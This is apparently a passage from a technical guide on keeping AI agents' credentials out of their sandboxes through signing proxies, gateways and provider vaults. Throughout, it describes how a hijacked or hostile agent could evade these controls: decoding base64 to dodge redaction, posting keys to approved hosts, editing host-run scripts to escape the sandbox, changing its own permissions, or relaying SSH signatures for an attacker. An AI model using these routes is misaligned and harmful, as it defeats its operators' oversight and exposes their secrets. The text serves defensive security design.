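Many other storage services, including Cloudflare R2 and Backblaze B2, copy AWS's signing method so that customers can use AWS's client software. Varlock can sign requests to these services too if the operator adds a rule for each service's domain.

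Signing proxies can fail in ways that substituting proxies don't. iron-proxy at first required an AWS signature on every request, including the CONNECT request that opens a tunnel. A CONNECT request never has one, so Python programs using AWS's boto3 library got a 400 error before they could send their signed request. According to iron-proxy's *Releases*, version 0.42.0 fixed this in June 2026.

#### Uploads

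The signature covers the body's hash but is sent in a header, before the body, so a signing proxy has to receive the whole body before it can forward anything. OpenShell buffers bodies of up to 10 MiB in this mode and rejects larger ones.

For S3, the client can put the text `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` where the body's hash would go. The proxy then signs only the headers and forwards the body as it arrives. TLS still protects the body in transit, but the signature no longer covers it. This doesn't work for services that require a signed body, and NVIDIA lists Bedrock as one of them.

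AWS's software can also split a large upload into chunks and sign each one. Aembit, which sells a credential-inserting proxy, calls these "rolling signatures". OpenShell can't reproduce them, but it can forward chunked uploads that don't use them. Varlock blocks both kinds of upload. Current AWS libraries use a chunked format for S3 uploads by default, so Varlock's error message includes the setting that turns it off.

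A proxy can replace chunk signatures. Aembit announced support for them in *Edge components release with AWS S3 uploads and multiple AWS STS support* (2025), with a default limit of 50 MiB that operators can change.

#### Links for other people

AWS also accepts a signature in the query string, which lets a program create a pre-signed URL, a temporary link to a private file. Suppose a user asks an agent for a link to send to a colleague. The AWS library signs the link inside the sandbox without contacting AWS, so the proxy can't correct the signature. When the colleague opens the link, their browser requests the file directly from AWS, which rejects the request because the link was signed with the placeholder.

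Varlock blocks pre-signed URLs even when the agent opens them itself. To create working URLs, the operator needs a tool outside the sandbox that holds the real key and signs URLs only for approved files.

### HMAC-signed APIs

Other services use HMAC with message formats of their own. Trading platforms often do, because a signature also protects the details of an order. iron-proxy lets the operator describe the format in a template, and gives an example for FalconX, a cryptocurrency broker:

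```
{{.Timestamp}}{{.Method}}{{.PathWithQuery}}{{.Body}}
```

For a made-up order, the proxy might sign this text:

```
1780000000POST/v1/orders{"quantity":1}
```

It puts the result in one header and the timestamp in another. FalconX also expects an API key and a passphrase in separate headers. A substituting proxy could insert both, but the login would still fail without the signature.

The operator has to get every detail of the format right, including whether the timestamp is in seconds or milliseconds and whether the signature is in base64 or hexadecimal, because one mistake makes every request fail. The fields to sign also vary between APIs, and Taurus' *HMAC Based Authentication* specifies its own list.

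iron-proxy rejects a request if its copy of the body is incomplete, because it would otherwise sign only part of what the agent sent. It also rejects chunked bodies unless the operator allows them.

### HTTP Message Signatures

*RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) defines a standard way to sign HTTP requests, which could replace these private formats. The signer chooses which parts of the request to cover and can use either a private key or HMAC with a shared secret. The service verifies private-key signatures with the matching public key.

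The standard allows for proxies that change requests in transit. If a service requires both an API key and a signature, and the signature doesn't cover the header containing the API key, a proxy can replace a placeholder in that header without invalidating the signature. If the signature does cover the header, the proxy has to replace the placeholder before signing the request.

In either case, some component has to hold the private signing key. form3tech-oss' *HTTPS signing proxy* keeps the key away from the client by intercepting the client's requests and signing them before sending them on.

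### DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, makes a stolen OAuth token useless by tying it to a private key. As Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define it, the client sends a new signed proof with each request. The proof contains:

- the request's method and address, without the query string;
- the time and a unique identifier;
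- a hash of the access token;
- a value chosen by the server, if the server requires one.

The hash defeats substitution even if the agent has the right private key. The agent's software hashes the placeholder and signs the result, and the proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real token. When the service hashes the real token, the result doesn't match the signed hash. The proxy therefore has to hold the private key and create the proof itself. Unlike an AWS signature, the proof doesn't cover the request body, so the proxy can forward large uploads without buffering them.

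An operator could also give the agent the real token and keep only the private key outside the sandbox. A stolen token would be useless on its own, but a hostile agent could ask for proofs with future timestamps and send them to an attacker along with the token. Fett and colleagues describe the same attack by malicious code in a browser. A server can prevent this attack by requiring each proof to include a value the attacker can't predict.

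DPoP works only if both the token's issuer and the service that receives the token support it, and few services do.

### Google service-account files

A Google service account is an identity for a program. Its owner can download a key file containing a private key, which Google's client libraries use like this:

1. The library writes a short statement of which account it is and what access it wants, and signs it with the private key.
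2. It sends the signed statement to Google's token address.
3. Google checks the signature and returns an access token, which expires after a while.
4. The library sends this token as an ordinary bearer token with each request.

A random placeholder string isn't a private key, so the library can't sign with it and never sends a request for the proxy to correct. A throwaway private key would let the library sign, but Google would reject the signature.

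The proxy can hold the key file and do all four steps itself. iron-proxy does this and renews the access token automatically. The library in the sandbox may still not continue until it has a token of its own, so iron-proxy intercepts the library's request to Google's token address and returns a fake token. The library sends the fake token with its next request, and the proxy replaces it with the real one.

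DocuSign, Salesforce, Box and Zoom also let programs exchange a signed statement for an access token. iron-proxy can make this exchange with each service, using that service's address and account details.

### Client certificates

In mutual TLS, the client's signature is valid for only one connection. An intercepting proxy opens its own connection to the service, so it can't pass on the signature from the agent's program.

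The proxy can hold the certificate and key and use them to authenticate to the service, as a service mesh's sidecar does. The agent's program then doesn't need a certificate. But the proxy has to support this, and the operator has to configure which certificate it uses for each service.

agentkernel classes TLS certificates and SSH keys as credentials that "must be real on disk" and writes them to files in the sandbox. Its manual acknowledges that an agent could send such a file to an unauthorised host and that the file also ends up in snapshots of the sandbox. Someone who restores an old snapshot may therefore find a key that still works.

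### SSH keys and signing services

SSH is a protocol for running commands on other computers, and developers also use it to send code to GitHub. The client logs in by signing data from the current connection with a private key. The login doesn't use HTTP, so an HTTP proxy can't inspect it.

A signing service solves the problem by holding the key and returning only signatures. ssh-agent, mentioned earlier, is one that most SSH software already supports. Docker can connect the sandbox to the ssh-agent on the operator's computer:

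1. The sandbox's `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` variable points to a socket that leads to ssh-agent on the host.
2. When the agent runs `git push` over SSH, the SSH program sends ssh-agent the data to sign.
3. ssh-agent returns the signature, and the private key stays on the host.

Git can use the same connection to sign commits, which shows others who made a change.

The agent can't copy the key but can get ssh-agent to sign nearly anything. If the user's key also opens a production server, the agent can log in there unless the sandbox's network rules prevent it. An attacker who can communicate with the sandbox could get around those rules by starting an SSH login on their own computer and having a hijacked agent pass the data to ssh-agent for signing. The attacker's session on the server can continue after the sandbox has shut down. A signed malicious commit would also remain valid.

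The operator can limit the damage by loading only a key made for this purpose, for example one that GitHub accepts for a single repository.

A signing service also receives less information about a request than a proxy does. An AWS string to sign contains only a hash of the request, so a service that receives just this string can't distinguish a download from a deletion. To apply the operator's rules as a signing proxy does, it would need the full request.

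A proxy can also handle the SSH connection itself. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, still in preview, logs in to SSH servers for the agent and records the commands the agent runs. This gives the operator more control than ssh-agent does, but the whole session passes through the proxy, including any private data the server returns.

### Database logins

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, normally checks passwords with a method called SCRAM. The client never sends the password, and the server doesn't store it. A login goes like this:

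1. The client names the user and sends a random value.
2. The server adds a random value of its own. It also sends a salt, which is another random value stored with the account, and the number of hashing rounds, usually 4,096.
3. The client calculates a proof from the password and the messages so far, and sends it.
4. The server checks the proof with values it derived from the password when the user set it. It then sends a signature to show that it has these values.

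The client calculates the proof as follows, where XOR combines two values bit by bit:

```
Salted    = the password hashed with the salt 4,096 times
ClientKey = HMAC(Salted, "Client Key")
Proof     = ClientKey XOR HMAC(SHA256(ClientKey), messages so far)
```

If the password is a placeholder, the client calculates the wrong proof. A proxy that knew the real password could substitute the right proof, but the login would still fail. In the last step, the client would disconnect because the server's signature wouldn't match the one it expects from the placeholder.

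The proxy therefore has to run two logins, much as it opens two TLS connections for HTTPS. It acts as a database server to the agent and as a client to the real database. This makes database logins harder to broker than HTTP headers. The proxy needs code for each kind of database, since MySQL's login works differently from PostgreSQL's.

iron-proxy has experimental support for PostgreSQL. The agent logs in to the proxy with a special username and password, and names the database it wants. The proxy looks up that database's real address and password, and logs in there. One password admits the agent to every database that the proxy serves, so anyone who steals it and can reach the proxy gets access to all of them.

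The proxy also has to control what the agent does after it logs in. iron-proxy can switch a session to a less powerful PostgreSQL role, and it blocks attempts to set a different one. Until version 0.43.0, released in June 2026, it allowed `RESET ALL` and `DISCARD ALL`, which could undo the restriction. Limiting the account's permissions in the database itself is safer, because it doesn't depend on the proxy recognising every dangerous command.

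Some operators avoid the problem by blocking such connections. The proxy in *proxy agents* (2026) accepts only HTTP and HTTPS, so a database client in the sandbox can't connect. The agent can still get the data if the operator offers it through a web API.

### Mail

Some SMTP and IMAP mail servers accept a password in base64, which a proxy could decode and replace as it does for HTTP Basic. Others send a challenge and expect a value calculated from the challenge and the password, which causes the same problem as SCRAM.

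Even the simple case needs a proxy that supports mail protocols, because a mail connection may begin unencrypted and switch to TLS partway through. A proxy built for HTTPS isn't designed to handle that switch.

Using the mail provider's web API is usually easier, because it accepts an ordinary bearer token. One of iron-proxy's examples gives an agent access to Gmail this way, with a read-only token. But existing mail programs don't work with the API, so the agent needs a tool written for it.

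### OAuth tokens

An OAuth access token is a bearer credential in a header, so a proxy can easily insert it, but keeping a valid one is harder. In an example from Fett and colleagues, the token expires after 2,677 seconds, or about 45 minutes. A proxy that stored it as a fixed secret would start to fail partway through a long task, when the token expired.

If the agent's software refreshes the token itself, the proxy has to capture the new token from the response, as Docker's proxy does. If the proxy refreshes the token, the response containing the new one doesn't reach the sandbox.

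iron-proxy stores the refresh token, gets access tokens when it needs them and keeps each one until it expires. If several requests need a new token at once, it asks for only one. This matters because some providers replace the refresh token each time and reject the old one, so two simultaneous refreshes could leave the proxy with a token that no longer works.

The proxy also needs a rule for failed refreshes. iron-proxy originally returned a 502 error, but in June 2026, version 0.44.0 changed the default to "fail open", which forwards the request without a login. The original default was better for agents because a 502 indicates that the problem is in the proxy, which an agent can't tell from the service's login error.

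#### The first consent

A proxy can refresh a token only after somebody has obtained the first one. To get a token for a GitHub account, the user usually logs in to GitHub in a browser and approves access. An agent can't do this without the user's password or a logged-in browser session, and leaking either would be worse than leaking the token.

agentgateway, the gateway from Posta's company, lets the user do this step outside the agent. In the company's commercial version, it works like this:

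1. When the user connects an agent program such as Claude Code, the user logs in through their employer's login service. The program receives a token that identifies the user to the gateway.
2. The agent makes its first call to a tool that needs GitHub and sends this token with it. The gateway looks for a GitHub token that belongs to this user and finds none.
3. The gateway returns an error with a link.
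4. The user opens the link in their own browser and approves the access on GitHub's site.
5. GitHub sends an access token and a refresh token to the gateway's token store, which files them under the user and the service.
6. The agent tries again. The gateway adds the user's GitHub token to the request, and the agent receives only the response.

Later calls skip the approval, and each user gets only their own token. However, an agent that works overnight will stop at the third step if nobody has approved access beforehand. A hijacked agent could also show the user a different link that asks them to approve an attacker's app. Users should therefore check the app's name on the approval page, or open these links from a page the agent doesn't control.

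A newer method called ID-JAG removes the approval page. The employer's login service issues a statement identifying the user, and an administrator decides in advance which access to allow. Both sides have to support the method, and Posta says GitHub doesn't accept these statements. The gateway still has to store the access token it receives.

For Claude Code and Codex, Docker runs the OAuth login on the operator's computer, so the token never enters the sandbox.

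### Giving the agent a short-lived credential

If the proxy can't perform a login, the operator can have a broker create a temporary credential and give it to the agent. Hartman lists ways to do this on the main platforms. AWS issues temporary keys with restricted permissions, Google and Microsoft Azure issue short-lived access tokens, and GitHub issues tokens limited to certain repositories.

Temporary AWS keys avoid the signing problems described above. The agent's software signs with a real key, so chunked uploads and pre-signed links work without help from the proxy. AWS only requires the client to add a session token to each request.

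The drawback is that the agent holds a real credential until it expires. An operator should use this method only where a signing proxy won't work, and give the credential only the permissions the task needs.

### Providers that Hermes doesn't cover

An operator may turn on a substituting proxy and assume that it protects every key. Nous Research lists two exceptions for its Hermes agent, which uses version 0.39 of iron-proxy:

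| Variable | Used for | Reason it isn't covered |
|---|---|---|
| `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Models on AWS Bedrock and SageMaker | The client signs each request |
| `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` | Models on Google's Vertex AI | The client gets a token with a service-account file |

If these variables are present, the sandbox holds the real credentials. Hermes shows a warning during setup and in its status report, but still starts the proxy. Nous Research explains that most developers' computers have these variables for unrelated tools, so refusing to start would affect many people who don't use AWS or Google models with the agent.

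The warning is easy to ignore for the same reason. An AWS key for managing a company's servers may be far more powerful than the model keys Hermes does protect. Nous Research advises operators who don't need these providers in the sandbox to remove the variables.

By June 2026, newer versions of iron-proxy could sign AWS requests and obtain Google tokens, but Hermes users won't benefit until Hermes adopts one of these versions and configures the features.

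### Schemes and remedies

| Scheme | Why replacement fails | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Signature Version 4 | The request contains a signature, not the secret | The proxy signs again | Trouble with large uploads and pre-signed links |
| Other HMAC-signed APIs | Same as AWS | The proxy signs in the service's format | The operator has to describe each format |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The signature needs a key that never travels | A signing proxy | The proxy has to know which parts to sign |
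| DPoP | The agent's proof contains the placeholder's hash | The proxy holds the private key and writes the proof | Few services support DPoP |
| Google service-account file | The client signs with the key before it gets a token | The proxy gets the token and gives the client a fake one | The proxy has to imitate Google's token address |
| Client certificate | The client's signature is valid for only one connection | The proxy presents the certificate | The operator has to set up each certificate |
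| SSH key | The client signs, and the login doesn't use HTTP | ssh-agent on the host, or an SSH proxy | With ssh-agent, the agent can have nearly anything signed |
| PostgreSQL with SCRAM | The client sends a proof, and also checks the server's | A proxy that runs two logins | Separate code for each kind of database |
| Mail | The login doesn't use HTTP, and may use a challenge | The provider's web API | Existing mail programs don't work |
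| OAuth | The token expires, and a person may have to approve the first one | A broker stores and refreshes tokens | The user has to be available for the first approval |

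## Where to insert the secret

A broker can add the real credential in the agent's harness, in a proxy next to the sandbox, in a gateway that many agents share, or on the model provider's servers. The choice affects which programs can use the credential, who has to keep it safe and how a hostile agent might get hold of it. To compare the places, suppose an agent needs the open issues in example/app, a private GitHub repository:

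```
GET /repos/example/app/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <the token>
```

### A tool wrapper in the harness

The harness can offer the model a tool such as `list_issues`. The model supplies the repository's name, and the tool's code adds the token and sends the request. The model can do only what the tool allows, so the operator can leave out dangerous actions such as deleting a repository. But somebody has to write a tool for each service or find an MCP server that provides one. Docker runs a gateway on the operator's computer that logs in to MCP servers for the agent and keeps their credentials out of the sandbox.

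*Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, a developer's blog series, describes a more general wrapper. The model writes the whole request and puts the marker `{{SECRET}}` where the key belongs. The GitHub request would go like this:

1. The operator stores the token in a file under the name GITHUB_PAT, along with the one domain that may receive it. The harness adds the name and the domain to the model's prompt, but not the token.
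2. The model calls a tool named `vault_request`. It gives api.github.com as the target, GITHUB_PAT as the secret and `Authorization: Bearer {{SECRET}}` as a header.
3. The harness checks that the target matches the secret's domain. It then runs curl in the sandbox, which sends the request, still with the marker, to a broker inside the harness.
4. The broker checks the domain again, replaces the marker with the token and forwards the request to api.github.com over HTTPS.
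5. The harness replaces any stored secret in the output with `[REDACTED]` and passes the rest to the model.

The model places the marker, so the broker doesn't need separate rules for how to send each service's key. In a test, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model running on the developer's own computer, put the marker in the right header for OpenAI's API. The model's prompt included examples of the common formats.

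The wrapper covers only requests that the model makes with this tool. If the model writes a script to fetch the issues, or runs `gh`, neither can replace the marker with the real token, so both fail to log in. An operator might then put the real token in an environment variable to get the script working, which would undo the protection.

#### What the shell can still read

The agent in the blog series also had a shell. In another test, the developer told the agent to print the secrets file. The shell had permission to read the file, so the command's output contained the real key, and only the redaction step kept the key from the model. The developer then searched the saved sessions and logs for the key and found no copies.

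That test used the simplest possible command. The redaction step matches only the exact key, so it would have missed the key if a command had printed the file in base64, which the model could have decoded. The sandbox blocks direct connections to the internet, but the agent could still use `vault_request` to post the key in a comment on GitHub, which is an approved host.

A tool wrapper therefore protects a key only if the agent has no shell or the shell can't reach the key by another route. The developer says the plain-text file is only for the demonstration and recommends loading keys from a secrets manager into the harness's memory. This works if commands in the sandbox can't log in to the secrets manager. The harness should also remove keys from the environment it passes to the shell.

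### A proxy outside the sandbox

A proxy that handles the sandbox's network traffic can insert the secret into requests from scripts and command-line tools as well as the model's tool calls. With Docker, the agent can run `gh`, which sends the request with the placeholder `proxy-managed`. The proxy on the operator's computer recognises api.github.com, gets the GitHub token and overwrites the header.

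Docker normally keeps the token in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux server without one, it uses a file that any program with the right permissions can read, so the operator must not share the folder containing it with the sandbox. Docker can also store a command such as `gh auth token` and run it on the host when the proxy needs the token. It caches the result for 55 minutes by default.

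Running a command on the host could let the agent escape the sandbox. If the command runs a helper script from the project folder, which the agent can edit, the agent could replace the script with its own code, and Docker would run that code on the host with the user's access. Docker therefore starts these commands in a new temporary folder and tells operators to keep helper scripts, and anything they load, out of folders the sandbox can write to.

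Kits that come with Docker's tool need no separate approval to use a credential. For any other kit, the user must approve each credential it requests and the domains that will receive it. In an automated run, nobody can approve the request, so the sandbox starts without the credential.

#### Modal's second container

In its example *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, Modal, a cloud company that hosts sandboxes, runs the proxy in its own container. Only that container has the key. It shares a private network with the sandbox's container, which has no other network access.

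The agent's code sends an unencrypted request to `http://egress-proxy:8080`. The proxy, a web server called Caddy, removes any Authorization header, adds the real key in the header the service expects, and forwards the request over HTTPS. Because the code addresses the proxy directly, the proxy doesn't have to impersonate the service. Modal's test program first tries to bypass the proxy, which fails, and then calls the proxy with the key `not-a-real-key`, which works.

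This separates the agent from the key better than an ordinary mesh sidecar does. Istio assumes that an attacker who takes over a service can also control the sidecar beside it. Modal's example also turns off Caddy's administration interface. But like other proxies that rely on a base URL setting, this one can't serve programs that call a fixed address.

Modal points out that the agent can still make unlimited calls, and suggests adding rate limits or path restrictions to the proxy. These are easy to add because the operator writes the proxy's configuration, but the operator also has to maintain it. In the example's code, the function that starts the second container is still marked experimental.

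#### LangSmith's hosted proxy

With LangSmith, which hosts sandboxes as well as recording what agents do, the hosting service runs the proxy. LangChain, the company behind it, documents how its coding agent Open SWE logs in to GitHub:

1. A program outside the sandbox gets a short-lived token from GitHub.
2. It adds the token to the sandbox's proxy rules. The API doesn't return the token afterwards.
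3. The agent runs `gh` with a placeholder in GH_TOKEN, and the proxy adds the real token to the request.

The program has to repeat the first two steps when it reuses the sandbox, because the token expires. Each update replaces the whole proxy configuration. If the program sends only the new GitHub rules, it deletes the sandbox's list of allowed hosts. The agent may then be able to reach any public host, and this could go unnoticed.

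An operator who doesn't want to store tokens with LangSmith can have the proxy request them from the operator's own server. The proxy sends a signed message that identifies the sandbox, and the server returns the headers to insert. If the server doesn't respond properly, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

LangSmith's proxy normally decrypts only traffic to hosts that have a rule. It can forward SSH and database connections, but it doesn't add credentials to them. An agent that logs in to a PostgreSQL database this way needs the real password in the sandbox, even though the proxy protects its GitHub token.

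### A proxy under the agent's own user account

A proxy on a developer's machine protects the key much less if the agent runs under the same user account. Operating systems mostly control access by account, so the agent can usually read whatever the proxy reads to get the key.

fnox can run this way. `gh` sends a placeholder and the proxy replaces it, as with Docker. But without fnox's optional sandbox, the agent can ignore the proxy settings, read fnox's configuration or run `fnox get`, which retrieves a secret. fnox prevents other programs from reading the proxy's memory, but that doesn't help if the agent can request the key with one command. The proxy also has a password, which keeps out the computer's other users but not the agent, whose environment contains it.

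A proxy that runs as the same user as the agent still helps prevent accidental leaks. If a script prints its environment variables, the log contains a placeholder instead of a GitHub token. The proxy doesn't protect the token from an agent that follows malicious instructions in a README to look for it.

The `--sandbox` option closes most of these gaps. The agent can connect only to the proxy, and can't read fnox's files or common credential folders such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It also can't change an existing repository's Git hooks, which are scripts that Git might later run outside the sandbox. If fnox can't set up the sandbox, it doesn't start the agent.

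The rest of the home folder stays readable, so a key in an unusual place is exposed unless the operator adds that place to the list. On a Mac, the agent can still contact the Keychain, where many programs store passwords. A separate virtual machine that contains only the project is safer, because the operator doesn't have to think of every place a key might be.

### A shared gateway

A company with many agents can run one gateway for all of them on a separate machine. Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy* describes such a gateway. The GitHub request would go like this:

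1. Infisical's launcher starts the agent and sets its proxy variables. They include a short-lived token that identifies the agent to the gateway.
2. The agent runs `gh`, which sends the request and the identity token to the gateway.
3. The gateway checks which services this agent may use, then fetches the GitHub token with its own, separate identity.
4. The gateway adds the GitHub token and forwards the request.

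Infisical has a permission called Proxy, which lets an agent use a secret without reading it. If the agent's identity also has permission to read that secret, the launcher won't start unless the operator overrides the check. This catches an easy mistake, since an agent that can read the secret from Infisical doesn't need the gateway.

Someone who steals the agent's identity token can't read the GitHub token, but can use it through the gateway until the identity token expires. Infisical therefore recommends a private network that only the agents' machines can reach. The gateway rechecks permissions every 60 seconds by default, so an administrator can cut off an agent within about a minute without changing the GitHub token.

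Infisical's gateway doesn't force traffic through it, so the company needs a firewall to stop programs that ignore the proxy settings from sending private files elsewhere.

OneCLI, an open-source gateway, gives each agent an access token and placeholders such as `FAKE_KEY`. It stores the secrets in encrypted form or gets them from a password manager such as Bitwarden when needed. It can serve a team or a single user. In single-user mode, the web dashboard that manages secrets and permissions has no login, so an agent on the same computer might be able to change its own permissions. The operator should block the agent's access to the dashboard's port.

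The sandbox doesn't contain the services' keys unless the operator has put them there. It does contain the user's files and an access token for the gateway, so the claim in OneCLI's *The vault for agents* that "a leaked sandbox leaks nothing" is too strong.

agentgateway, from Posta's company, can also distinguish between the people using an agent. Once a user has approved access to GitHub, it uses that user's own token, so GitHub returns the issues only if the user has access to example/app. A gateway with one company-wide GitHub token would have to make that check itself.

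A shared gateway gives a security team one place to log requests and withdraw access, but it's a more valuable target than a proxy for one sandbox. It can also make a company dependent on a vendor's plans. In *Agent Proxy*, Infisical announced that product as the "commercial grade successor" to Agent Vault, which it had launched in April. Infisical has since deprecated the Agent Proxy in favour of Agent Vault, so customers have to set up their services again before it removes the old ones.

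### What an OpenShell sandbox holds

NVIDIA's OpenShell combines a central gateway with a proxy in each sandbox. The gateway stores credentials and sends them to a supervisor program, which NVIDIA describes as running "inside every sandbox workload". The supervisor starts the agent as a restricted process and inserts credentials into the agent's requests. The real GitHub token is therefore inside the sandbox, although the agent has only a placeholder for it.

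What each part holds depends on the credential:

| Credential | Agent | Supervisor | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Placeholder | Real token | Real token |
| Short-lived access token for Microsoft email | Placeholder | Real token | Real token |
| Refresh token for Microsoft email | Nothing | Nothing | Real token |
| Key for a model, used through OpenShell's own route | Nothing | Unclear | Real key |

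The last row is unclear because NVIDIA's descriptions conflict. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says a router inside the sandbox handles these model requests, but also that the gateway adds the key "on the host side".

The operating system separates the agent from the supervisor. The agent runs as an ordinary user, and OpenShell blocks the system calls it could use to read another process's memory. By default, OpenShell starts the sandbox even if the computer doesn't support its file restrictions, but operators can change this with the `hard_requirement` setting. An agent that gained full control of its container could probably read the supervisor's credentials, whereas Docker keeps credentials outside the sandbox.

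OpenShell's proxy runs inside the sandbox, so it can identify the program that opened each connection. An operator can allow `gh` to reach GitHub but block a Python script, and OpenShell detects if someone replaces the `gh` program with another. Identifying the program is harder for a gateway on a different machine, which receives only the request. These checks don't stop a hostile agent from running `gh` itself.

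OpenShell's documentation, and perhaps its behaviour, has also changed over time. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), last updated in March, says that the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables". According to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, a credential's list of hosts didn't yet limit where the proxy could insert the credential. NVIDIA's current manual describes placeholders and a 403 error for requests to hosts not on the list.

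An operator should therefore test the installed version with a worthless credential. Printing the credential's environment variable inside the sandbox should show a string that starts with `openshell:resolve:env:`. Sending that string to an allowed host that isn't on the credential's list should produce the 403 error.

### The model provider's servers

If the agent runs on the model provider's servers, the provider can insert the secret there. Anthropic's managed agents use a vault, which handles MCP server tokens differently from environment variables.

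To get the issues through an MCP server, the operator stores a token together with the server's address. When the model calls the server's tool, Anthropic uses the stored token to log in. According to Anthropic, the operator can't change the server's address later. Someone who can edit the vault therefore can't redirect an existing token to their own server, whereas an administrator can redirect a Daytona secret. Anthropic can also renew OAuth tokens and test whether one still works. A test is worth running before an agent works overnight, when nobody is there to approve access again.

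To fetch GitHub issues with `gh`, the operator stores the GitHub token as an environment variable and lists the hosts that may receive it. The sandbox holds a placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the token when the request leaves the sandbox. Unlike an MCP server's address, the list of hosts can change later, so the operator should restrict who can edit it.

Some agents need both methods. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the note-taking company Notion says it added its command-line tool alongside its MCP tools so that agents could upload files. Anthropic says most command-line tools work this way if they send their key in an HTTP request. If the operator changes a key in the vault, running agents use the new one in their next request.

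OpenAI's domain secrets do the same job as Anthropic's environment variables. The developer's program gives OpenAI the secret, its name and the permitted domain when setting up the container's network access. A command in the container can then use `$GITHUB_TOKEN` in a request to api.github.com, and OpenAI's sidecar inserts the real token. The program has to supply the real secret, so the developer still needs a safe place to store it.

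Both services require the operator to trust the model provider with the real key. A company that already sends the provider its code may accept this, but a GitHub token with write access also lets the provider change that code. The operator can't inspect the proxy. The proxy also covers only agents on the provider's servers, so the company may need another one for agents on its developers' laptops.

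### Git

An agent that can list a repository's issues may not be able to clone it. `gh` calls api.github.com, but Git connects to github.com, either over SSH or over HTTPS with a Basic authentication header. The credential therefore has to cover a second host, and over HTTPS, a secret-substituting proxy has to decode the header to find the placeholder.

Docker's GitHub credential covers both hosts, and Docker can also forward SSH signing requests to the operator's computer. In LangSmith, Open SWE uses two proxy rules for GitHub. Infisical's gateway can't handle SSH, so Git has to use HTTPS. fnox's developers found that Git sends its HTTPS traffic through their proxy and trusts the proxy's certificate authority, but fnox's sandbox disconnects Git from ssh-agent. *Providers v2* shows OpenShell's standard GitHub profile with read-only access to github.com, so an agent that needs to push code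 would probably need a broader rule.

Anthropic's vault has no credential type for Git. An operator who plans to use an environment variable for Git should first try cloning from and pushing to a test repository. The operator can also check the repository's `.git/config` file afterwards, because tools sometimes write a token into the repository's address there, where any command in the sandbox can read it.

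### Should the agent get a short-lived token instead?

Hartman's CB4A proposal describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access. The broker can act as a proxy and keep the credential, give the agent a short-lived token, or hand over the real key. Hartman prefers the short-lived token, while Posta argues for the proxy.

With a short-lived token, the broker would check the operator's policy and get a token from GitHub that can only read issues in example/app. The agent would then call GitHub directly. This has several advantages:

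- Nobody has to decrypt the agent's traffic, so programs that pin certificates keep working.
- The agent's software can sign requests itself, which avoids the trouble with AWS uploads and links.
- The broker doesn't see the agent's data, and a broker failure doesn't interrupt work until the token expires.
- GitHub enforces the token's limits, whereas a proxy needs rules of its own to restrict a powerful key.

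Posta's main objection is that a short-lived token still works for whoever gets a copy. GitHub's app tokens last an hour, so an attacker who steals one after five minutes has 55 minutes to use it from any computer, which is plenty of time to copy a repository. With a proxy, the attacker has to work through the agent, and the operator can block the next request.

A proxy also works with services that issue only fixed API keys, where a broker has no short-lived token to give the agent. Posta's company sells a gateway, but these arguments hold for free proxies too.

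Posta has the stronger argument for ordinary web requests, because a proxy removes the risk of a stolen token, while a short lifetime only reduces it. An operator can also use both, which is the best arrangement for any service that supports it. Open SWE gets a short-lived GitHub token and gives it to LangSmith's proxy instead of to the agent, and OpenShell does the same with Microsoft email tokens. The agent never has a copy of the token, and GitHub or Microsoft limits what the token can do.

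Giving the agent a short-lived token makes sense where a proxy won't work, for example when the agent has to create pre-signed AWS links. Giving it the real key should be the last resort, because the operator then has to replace the key after any suspected leak. A key made only for that agent, with as few permissions as possible, limits the damage from a leak.

### Choosing a place

| Place | Who runs it | What the operator has to trust | What it covers | How a hostile agent might get around it |
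|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | The agent's developer | The harness and each tool's code | Calls to the tool | Read the key with a shell |
| Proxy under the agent's user account | The agent's user | The proxy, and the agent not to look for the key | Programs that use the proxy settings | Read the key's source, or request the key from the proxy's own tools |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | The user or a hosting company | The proxy, its host and the sandbox's isolation | Usually web requests from any program in the sandbox | Escape from the sandbox, or change a script that the host runs |
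| Shared gateway | A company's security team | The gateway, its vault and the company's network rules | Web requests sent through it | Connect directly, though without the key |
| Model provider | The provider | The provider | Agents on the provider's servers | Break the provider's isolation |
| Short-lived token | Whoever runs the broker | The broker, and the service to enforce the token's limits | Anything the service accepts the token for | Copy the token and use it elsewhere until it expires |

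A tool wrapper is enough for an agent that has no shell and performs a few fixed actions, such as looking up customers' orders. It's also the easiest place to limit those actions, so it can be worth having even when a proxy inserts the key.

For a coding agent on a developer's computer, a proxy outside the sandbox is the best choice, because the agent needs a shell and uses programs that nobody can list in advance. A proxy that runs under the same user account as the agent protects only against accidents. If the sandbox runs at a hosting company, the company's own proxy is usually less work than a separate one, as long as it supports every service the agent logs in to.

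A shared gateway is worthwhile when many agents use the same services or several teams need one set of rules. It should run on a separate machine, and the network should block other routes out of the sandboxes. A single developer gains little from it and has another server to maintain.

The model provider's vault suits agents that already run on the provider's servers and use public web services. It's a poor fit if company policy forbids sharing keys with the provider, or if the agent needs an internal system that the provider's servers can't reach.

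## The danger of holding every secret in one place

A broker reduces the number of places where a key can leak, but a break-in at the broker can expose every key. Suppose a company runs 50 sandboxes, each with a different customer's database password. Without a broker, an intruder in one sandbox gets one password. With a broker, that intruder gets only a placeholder, but an intruder in the broker gets all 50 passwords. This risk is easier to accept if the sandboxes would otherwise all hold the same key, because a break-in at any of them would expose it.

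### What an intruder gains

An intruder who copies the vault gets every secret, including keys that no agent has used for months, but also needs the decryption key if the vault encrypts them. The running proxy's memory contains fewer secrets, but they are in plain text. It holds the secrets in current requests, any tokens the proxy has cached, and the proxy's own login to the vault, which may be enough to fetch the rest.

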